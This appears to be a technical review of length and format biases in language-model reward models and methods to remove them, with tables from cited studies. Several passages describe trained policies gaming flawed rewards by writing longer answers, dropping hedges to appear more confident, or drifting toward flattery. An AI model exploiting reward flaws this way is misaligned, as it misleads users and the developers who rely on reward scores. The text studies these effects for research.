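Both experiments use artificial data, and few natural spurious features have a correlation with quality close to 0.99. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared 10% and 90% spurious correlation on several synthetic tasks. Models "often but not always" got worse at the higher level, and preference-based training was relatively robust in mathematical reasoning. The theory covers DPO with fixed features. A linear reward head on frozen hidden states would have the same loss, but training a reward model normally changes the hidden states too.

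### Training with ties

Moya and colleagues propose a data augmentation method they call tie training. The developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and picks the winner of each pair at random. The loss function stays the same.

In the two-cue example, a tie is a pair in which the quality cue favours neither answer and one answer is longer. The trained model gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.22 if the random label favours that answer and 1.61 if it doesn't. The average is 0.92, whereas a model that ignored length would have a loss of 0.69. Training on ties therefore lowers the length weight. It doesn't directly change the quality weight, which has no effect on the score difference in a tie.

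With one tie for every three ordinary pairs, the best-fitting weights become 1.00 for quality and 0.89 for length. The model now follows the quality cue whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy is 75% on all three kinds of test pairs. The bias is smaller, but longer answers still get higher scores, so a policy trained on those scores could raise its score by writing more.

In the hotel experiment, Thornley and colleagues compared ties that differ strongly in spurious features with ties that differ little:

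| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% weakly contrasting ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% strongly contrasting ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so quantity can't explain the ten-point difference between them in the last column. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), achieved comparable reductions with fewer, selectively chosen ties. One of its selection rules takes the ties on which the model's two scores differ most.

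The method doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features, provided that the ties happen to differ in them. But someone must judge that the answers are equally good. If that judge also favors longer answers, the supposed ties will pair a longer, slightly worse answer with a shorter, better one. Thornley and colleagues accept that ties can't take the model beyond the most careful judgment available, though they can reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance.

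### Where the correlations come from

Annotators' tastes are the simplest source of these biases. Some annotators like thorough answers, a friendly tone or lists (as in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues), and they choose accordingly.

Annotators may also take shortcuts. Comparing two long answers on an unfamiliar subject is hard, and an annotator who skims has to go by what is visible at a glance, such as length and formatting. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that annotators took longer over longer texts, with a median correlation between time and length of 0.47 for individual annotators, but it raises the possibility that they skip parts of the texts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, and others who form a weak preference on the spot from whatever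 is salient.

The way answers are sampled can make surface features correlate with preference. Suppose a dataset pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, and the strong model writes longer answers. Length will then predict which answer annotators choose, even if they judge only content. So will any other feature that is more common in the strong model's answers, such as a particular opening phrase.

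### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova's *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026) looked for such traces of data collection in two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 language models, which yields 57,900 pairs. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, and a single model wrote all the answers.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter scalar reward model 25 times, leaving out a different set of users each time. Every pair was in the training data of 20 of these models and absent from that of the other five. A pair's memorisation score is

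$$M = \mathbb{E}\,[\,P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{seen}\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{unseen}\,]$$

If the 20 models give the chosen answer a probability of 95% on average and the other five give it 40%, the score is 0.55. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these quantities from 84 properties of the answers and from the datasets' records about users and models. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, gave the average size of each group's contribution:

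| Group of properties | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen | PRISM: M | Community: seen | Community: unseen | Community: M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| User characteristics | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
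| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote the answer mattered most. The reward models never received this information, so they must have inferred it from the style of the text. Their ranking of the 21 models closely matched the users' ranking (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85). They did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually popular model had written the rejected answer, but did much better on such pairs after training on them. They had apparently learned which models people tend to like and memorised the exceptions.

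Length follows the same pattern, contributing about twice as much to the results on unseen pairs as on seen ones. In the two-cue example, a large model can lower its training loss by memorising the pairs in which the shorter answer won, but it still scores longer answers higher on new pairs.

The finding on user sampling comes from Community Alignment, where the models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or topics, but nearly all the less educated users had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people like them. They conclude that the reward models memorised a trace of the recruitment process. This is harder to accept than the result on model identity, because each training run still included many other users from the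 second wave, so a trait common to the wave should have carried over to the users left out. Choices that vary a lot from person to person would also explain the result.

These figures show only associations, and with only five models per pair, the estimates for unseen pairs are noisy. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave better accuracy on held-out pairs (65% against 63% on PRISM). Ordinary reward models may therefore memorise less. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

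### Bias or preference?

Two groups of annotators might both choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, one because it values the extra detail and the other because it takes length as a sign of effort. If they make the same choices, a reward model trained on either group ends up with the same weights, though only the second group has taught it a bias. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however much of it there is, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

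Moya and colleagues assume in their theory that people's preferences would stay the same if only the spurious features changed. They also grant that such features can influence annotators, and call them spurious because they should not determine what the policy does. Calling a feature spurious is therefore a decision about what the policy is for, and it can't be learned from preference pairs, however many are collected.

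Annotators who change their judgments when asked again may have had no real preference, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends excluding such judgments or giving them less weight. But this test would not filter out a consistent preference for long answers, even if the length doesn't help readers.

An independent standard is more useful where one exists. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with ratings on safety-critical points. In mathematics, the correct solution can serve as the standard. For tone and layout, the only standard is often what readers like, and comparing against a human majority, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, can't reveal a bias that most people share. Developers then have to decide which of the annotators' preferences the reward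 should reflect.

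## How far can the bias be removed with the reward head kept?

Developers can reduce bias in a scalar reward model by changing its training data, architecture or loss function, or by adjusting its scores after training. Some of these methods bring a known bias close to zero on fixed test data. It is less certain that policies trained on the corrected scores give better answers. Both findings matter for evaluating judges without a reward head, because debiased scalar models are the baseline for comparison.

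### Changing the training data

The simplest approach is to discard training pairs until the longer answer is preferred in only half of those left. Singhal and colleagues tried this, and Lamparth and colleagues include the results in a survey of 30 works on debiasing. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from the bias itself, since favouring length helps on held-out pairs in which the longer answer is usually preferred. Reweighting pairs can sacrifice less accuracy than discarding them. The Gemma model that Wang and colleagues retrained this way lost only 1.4 points on RewardBench 2.

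Adding training pairs avoids discarding data. In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built extra pairs by mixing answers from different prompts. In these pairs, an answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. Neither outcome depends on length or formatting, so the extra pairs weaken the link between such features and winning. But none of them compares the same content at two lengths.

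Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) make that comparison in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant for 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. One kind keeps an answer's meaning but matches the length of the other answer in the pair, for example by cutting repetition or adding filler. The other kind keeps the length but changes the content, for example by removing details or replacing true information with false.

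Next, they used a reference reward model to find pairs in which length decides the ranking. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but scores B above A′, a version of A cut to B's length. If A′ has the same content as A, then A ranked first only because of its length. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a pair is length-biased if more than half of its comparisons reverse in this way, and 47% of the pairs qualified.

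The new training data teach the reward model to prefer B to A′, and A to A″, a variant of the same length with worse content. The data contain about 412,000 pairs.

The label "B beats A′" comes from a reward model's reversal, not from a person. If GPT-4o-mini cut something useful when it shortened A, B may deserve to beat A′ even though A was the better answer. The pairs of A and A″ could also introduce a new spurious feature, because the edited text loses in every pair and a reward model can lower its loss by recognising GPT-4o-mini's edits.

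Kim and colleagues tested the result on human comparisons in which the preferred answer was much shorter. A 3-billion-parameter reward model had picked the right answer in 24.9% of these pairs, and retraining on the new data raised this to 49.3%. This removed the strong preference for length but left accuracy at about chance. On RewardBench, accuracy in the chat category fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. All four categories ended between 49% and 53%, close to what guessing would achieve, though Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance.

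A lighter form of retraining, which froze the reward head and adjusted only small matrices added to the layers below it, left accuracy on the short-answer pairs at 24.8%. The bias may have been partly in the head, or the lighter training may have been too weak, and no run distinguished between these explanations.

### A second head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the data alone and gave the reward model two heads on the same hidden state. During training, the score is the sum of a quality score and a length score:

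$$r = r_Q + r_L$$

The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum. A second term in the loss shapes the two parts:

$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards 1. The model can still use length to predict people's choices during training, through the length score, so the quality score is less likely to depend on length. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q alone.

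In the original experiments, the quality score's correlation with length fell to nearly zero, and accuracy on preference pairs stayed almost the same. Policies trained on this score also did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Kim and colleagues got a less favourable result when they rebuilt ODIN on their own 3-billion-parameter model. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared the policies' answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for which a language model judges the answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in answer length.

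| Reward model used | RewardBench average | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Policy's length-controlled win rate | Policy's average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy had a win rate of 17.0%. ODIN lowered it while halving the length of the answers. The counterfactual pairs led to almost equally short answers but more than doubled the win rate, so shortness alone can't explain their success. The two debiased reward models have nearly identical results on RewardBench, yet the policy trained with the counterfactual pairs won three times as often as the one trained with ODIN. This version of ODIN was rebuilt for a paper on a competing method and tested on a weak base model, so its results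 are weak evidence against the original.

ODIN's penalty can also miss a length bias, because correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to answers of 200 words and none to answers of 100 or 300 words. If answers of 100 and 300 words are equally common, the scores have no correlation with length, but a policy would still gain reward by writing 200-word answers.

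### Penalising information about the bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace the correlation with mutual information, which is zero only if one quantity gives no clue at all to another. Their objective is

$$\max\; I(\text{choice};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{choice};\, b)$$

where "choice" is the reward model's preference between the two answers, b is a label for the bias (for example, which answer is longer), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, training maximises a lower bound on the first term, which amounts to minimising the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

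The second term is hard to compute, so Li and colleagues use an upper bound. The choice depends on the last hidden states, so it can't contain more information about b than they do. They therefore train a small classifier q to guess b from Δh, the difference between the two answers' hidden states. The bound compares the log-probability that q gives to the correct labels with the log-probability it gives to labels from other pairs in the batch:

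$$I(\text{choice};\,b) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_i[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{i,j}[\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)]$$

If both labels are equally common and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the first average is −0.11 and the second is −1.20, so the penalty is about 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, both averages are −0.69 and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between the classifier, which learns to find the bias in the hidden states, and the reward model, which learns to change its hidden states to make the bias harder to find.

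The method can handle any dependence on b, linear or nonlinear, but someone must first name the bias and label every pair for it. It also penalises legitimate information. If better answers tend to be longer, hidden states that help predict which answer is better also help predict which is longer. Li and colleagues report such a trade-off between learning preferences and removing bias when they vary λ.

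In the length experiment, the new loss had a modest effect. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 with the new loss, the lowest of the methods compared. The ordinary model's scores correlated with length even though the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average, and Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry loss itself is prone to pick up a preference for length. But the correlation was calculated by pooling answers to different prompts, which can inflate it.

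The effect on a policy was larger. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 62.8% on nine benchmarks before PPO, 63.3% after PPO with an ordinary reward model, and 66.2% with the debiased one. About three-quarters of the gain from 62.8% to 66.2% came from TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 32.6% before PPO, 49.0% with the ordinary reward model, and 55.9% with the debiased one.

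#### The sycophancy and format tests

To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues planted a bias in human preference data. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of one answer in some of the training pairs and varied how often that answer was the preferred one. Then they tested the reward models on clean pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer. These are the results when 80% of the training data contained the phrase:

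| How often the phrase was on the preferred answer | Ordinary model, clean pairs | Ordinary model, phrase on worse answer | Debiased model, clean pairs | Debiased model, phrase on worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

A reward model unaffected by the phrase would be equally accurate on both kinds of test pair. When the phrase usually came with the preferred answer in training, the debiased model came close to this, with a gap of 1.0 point, compared with 6.7 for the ordinary model. But when the phrase carried no information in training, the debiased model was 4.1 points more accurate with the phrase on the worse answer, apparently because it had learned to score answers lower if they contained the phrase. The test adds the phrase only to worse answers, so this penalty raises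 accuracy and looks like robustness. Adding the phrase to better answers as well would reveal the penalty.

The test also covers only one fixed phrase. Removing that phrase's effect is easier than removing harmful agreement while keeping helpful agreement, which Fein and colleagues' method could not do.

To test format bias, Li and colleagues followed an existing recipe and planted pairs that falsely favour bold text (0.7% of the training pairs) or lists (1.4%). An ordinary reward model trained on this data chose bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. The new loss reduced both figures to about 52%, but so did deleting the planted pairs.

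The new loss's main advantage over deletion was in accuracy on RewardBench, which was 0.8 to 15.7 points higher, depending on the category. Some of that advantage is suspicious, because deleting about 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled, lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points compared with leaving it in. That drop is hard to explain unless the training runs also differed in some other way.

### Correcting a finished model

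Retraining is expensive, and many developers use reward models that others have trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores alone. They score a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve f of score against length, and subtract it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(\text{length}(y))$$

The correction assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. In its developers' tests, it raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models.

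Lamparth and colleagues tested the correction under best-of-n sampling. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and five reward models chose among them. On AlpacaEval, the correction worked as designed: the correlation between reward and length across all answers fell in size from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over the five models. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and there the correlations were as follows:

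| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

The correction worked well for the old DeBERTa model. On AlpacaEval, three of the four newer models depended more on length after the correction than before, and all four now favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K, all four favoured longer answers, again more strongly than before.

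For example, one prompt might have answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, while another prompt, which needs more detail, has answers of 300 and 320 words that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting this trend removes the overall correlation but creates a bias against length within each prompt, where the longer answer now scores about 0.2 less than the shorter one.

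The opposite result on GSM8K would make sense if harder problems lead to longer solutions and lower scores. Scores would then fall as length increases, and subtracting that trend would give longer solutions a bonus.

The deeper problem is that scores can be compared only within a prompt, so the trend across prompts has no fixed meaning. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting each prompt's average before measuring a feature's effect.

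Answers chosen using the corrected scores were not consistently worse. Against answers chosen using the uncorrected scores, their length-controlled win rates ranged from 48.2% to 51.2% across five reward models, with two significantly below 50% and two significantly above. Differences this small could partly reflect the measure itself, because instructing a model to write shorter or longer answers can also change its length-controlled win rate. The clearest loss was in mathematics, where the accuracy of answers chosen using AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

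Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a length direction from the hidden state, did better in the same test. It estimates the direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't distort it. On AlpacaEval, it brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and raised the win rate above 50% for all but AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the win rate was 46.2%. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers and ran the rival correction at a standard strength without tuning it for each model.

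### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues also examine what happens when a correction works and the policy does become less biased towards length. For the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier, they subtracted a penalty from Skywork-Llama-8B's score r and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the result:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

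With λ at 8, every 100 tokens lowered the reward by 8 points. Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and each setting was repeated with four random seeds. Confidence was measured by asking the trained models factual questions and having them state the probability that their answer was right.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
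|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Multiple-choice accuracy stayed level, so adding it to a test of length would not have revealed the harm.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, and a length penalty lowers the score further because hedges add words. Dropping hedges therefore raises the policy's reward in two ways.

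This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new gap between them comes from the fall. The researchers did not test whether the policy's extra confidence earned it more reward. A strong penalty might simply damage recall of facts in short answers. The size of the damage is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment is stronger evidence of harm than of a bias towards confidence taking over.

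The general pattern has some support from experiments cited by Lamparth and colleagues, in which Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three other language models. The policies still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests. However, the study did not compare the number of refusals with and without the penalty.

#### Why suppressing one feature moves others

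A policy can't change the length of its answers in isolation. If it moves towards shorter answers, it also moves towards whatever usually goes with shortness in its own writing. Lamparth and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Suppose the reference policy's answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each with a normal distribution and a variance of 1. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of these features. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights c, the policy that maximises the reinforcement-learning objective shifts their averages by

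$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,c$$

Now let a biased reward model give a weight of 1 to each of the three features, when only quality should count. A correction sets the weight on length to zero. Relative to the policy trained on the uncorrected reward, the average of any feature j then changes by

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma_{j,\text{length}}$$

The outcome therefore depends on how length varies with the other features in the reference policy's answers. With β at 1, four different reference policies give four different results:

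| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | better answers, but more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any test on one fixed set of answers gives the same result for all four. This is the core of Lamparth and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, that such tests can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one.

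The proof applies only when the test answers differ statistically from the reference policy's own. If the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the reference policy rarely writes.

The researchers also define substitution broadly. It includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, as long as quality doesn't improve. In the example in their proof, the second spurious feature becomes weaker, so substitution doesn't always mean that a new bias has grown.

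Such links exist in real answers. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery. In the GRPO experiment, though, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave up its answer when the user objected.

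### What a fair test of debiasing needs

A fair test of a correction has to apply the corrected reward model to a policy, through best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, and examine the resulting answers. It needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's faults, such as whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct. It must also measure biases that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Because the result can depend on the reference policy, they recommend repeating the test with two policies from different model families.

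A correction can also change the scale of the scores. If it halves every difference between scores, the ranking of answers and the accuracy on RewardBench stay the same. But the reinforcement-learning objective weighs reward against the KL penalty, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient, β. The policy will then stay closer to the reference model and may look less biased for that reason alone. Reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction would show whether the scale changed.

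When a correction makes answers worse, trying it at partial strength helps find the cause. If half strength improves the answers, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something that readers value, such as useful detail in long answers.

Tests on fixed answers still have some value. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of PPO. Such a test can help a developer reject a poor reward model, but it can't reliably predict which of two models with similar scores will give better results.

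None of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey reports enough to establish that it removed a bias without side effects. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those results come from the researchers' own re-tests. Twelve others report better policies but leave out some of the measurements needed to rule out a new bias. These include ODIN and the work of Kim and colleagues, who measured their policies' win rates and answer lengths but not their confidence or sycophancy. Even passing the full test would show only that the biases tested for had not grown.

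## Does dropping the reward head help by itself?

To isolate the reward head's effect, researchers have to remove it without changing anything else, such as by letting the judge write a rationale. They can do this with an implicit reward, which comes from the probability of the answer itself, or a verdict-token reward, which comes from the probability of "Yes". In experiments so far, an implicit reward usually made a model more sensitive to the exact wording of answers than a head did, while a verdict-token reward behaved much like a head.

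*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of reward models with a head and implicit-reward models. Both kinds were trained on preference data, starting from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The models with a head were more accurate in about half of the experiments (52%) on held-out pairs from the training source, and in over 90% on pairs from other sources. The differences were small, with implicit-reward models losing 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

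They also used both designs to label new training data. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote answers, one of the reward models picked better and worse ones, and they trained the Gemma model on these choices with DPO. Over two rounds, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the reward head, and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

Lin and colleagues trained the two designs with different learning rates and for different numbers of passes through the data, so the head may not explain the whole gap. Razin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) matched the training more closely. They used the same base model, preference pairs, Bradley–Terry loss and learning rate for their models with a head and their implicit-reward models, and checked that both designs fitted the training pairs about equally well.

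### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by analyzing how training on one preference pair changes the reward of an answer not used in training. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed, so training changes only the head u or, for an implicit reward, the vocabulary matrix.

With a head, the score is u·h. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the hidden states for the chosen and the rejected answer, η the learning rate, and g the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss moves the head towards the chosen answer:

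$$u \leftarrow u + \eta g\,(h^{+} - h^{-})$$

The score of an unseen answer with hidden state h̄ therefore changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta g\;\bar h \cdot (h^{+} - h^{-})$$

The words of the answer matter only through its hidden state. Suppose hidden states had two entries, with (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no" and (0.9, 0.3) for "certainly". If people chose "yes" over "no", with η = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the score of "yes" would rise by 0.10. The score of "certainly" would rise by 0.09, even if the word had never appeared in training, because its hidden state is similar to that of "yes".

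With an implicit reward, the score comes from the answer's probability. For an answer of one token y, that probability depends on the hidden state h(x) at the end of the prompt and on the token's own row U_y in the vocabulary matrix:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = U_y \cdot h(x) - \log \sum_v e^{U_v \cdot h(x)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two answers. The same training step then changes two rows of the matrix and no others:

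$$U_{\text{yes}} \leftarrow U_{\text{yes}} + \eta\beta g\,h(x), \qquad U_{\text{no}} \leftarrow U_{\text{no}} - \eta\beta g\,h(x)$$

The step doesn't change the row for "certainly", so the word's probability changes only because all probabilities must add up to 1. If "yes" was already more probable than "no", the step raises the sum, and "certainly" loses reward even though it means the same as the chosen answer. "Nope" changes by exactly as much as "certainly", so the model learns nothing about which of the two is better.

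### Answers made of unseen words

The theorem on unseen tokens generalises this example. It assumes that hidden states stay fixed, every training answer is a single token, both designs can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test answers are also single tokens, none of which is a training answer. Under these conditions, both designs reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%, however long training continues.

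The head can do better. Its direction approaches that of u*, the shortest vector that gives every chosen training answer a score at least 1 higher than the rejected one. After enough training, the head correctly ranks every test pair that u* ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the hidden states. If "certainly" and "yes" have similar states, what the head learns about one will carry over to the other, but if the base model represents them as unrelated, the theorem gives no guarantee that it will.

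Real answers are longer and share most of their tokens with training answers, and training normally changes the hidden states as well, so the theorem describes an extreme case. For longer answers, still with fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues derive a more complicated formula:

$$\Delta r \approx \eta g \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho^{+}_{k,l}\; \bar h_k \cdot h^{+}_l \;-\; \sum_{k,l} \rho^{-}_{k,l}\; \bar h_k \cdot h^{-}_l \Big)$$

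The sums compare every token of the unseen answer with every token of the chosen and the rejected one, and each h is the hidden state just before the token in question. Similar hidden states count here too, but the coefficient ρ can turn their effect around. If a is the token in the unseen answer, b the token in the training answer, and p and q are the model's next-token probabilities at those two places, then

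$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(b) - q(a) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model expects "yes" and "certainly" with a probability of 0.5 each at both places, and the chosen answer has "yes". If the unseen answer also has "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and similar hidden states raise its reward. If it has "certainly", ρ is −0.5, and similar hidden states lower its reward. Synonyms are especially exposed to this effect, because they are probable in the same places and so compete for the same probability.

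### Agreement in other words

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. All the chosen answers expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and all the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They wrote four answers of each kind and trained on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. This time training changed all the weights, including those that produce the hidden states.

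They then tested the models on the same answers and on paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

| Answers | Prompts | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | training and new | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | new | 1.00 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, so the implicit-reward models had learned to rank the paraphrases the wrong way round, as expected from the coefficient ρ. The models with a head could rely on a distinction that already existed in the base models. The vector u*, calculated from hidden states before any reward training, correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned base models and about 97% of them for the others.

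Competition between synonyms may not fully explain the near-zero accuracy, because the set of answers is so small. Both paraphrases that express agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training answers. Training made "My" less probable as the first word of an answer, which alone would lower the paraphrases' implicit reward. The reward would still depend on tokens rather than meaning, but the low accuracy may be due in large part to the particular phrases used.

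### Ordinary preferences and mathematics

The larger experiments use six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with three training runs for each design. In one setting, Razin and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They then tested them on new UltraFeedback pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the answers (token-level shifts), and on mathematics and code (domain shifts). A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that changed the meaning.

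In the other setting, they trained on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The mathematics part of RewardBench then counts as a change of wording, and general instructions and code count as a change of domain. They also trained verdict-token models on the same pairs. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Verdict token | Implicit reward |
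|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
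| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
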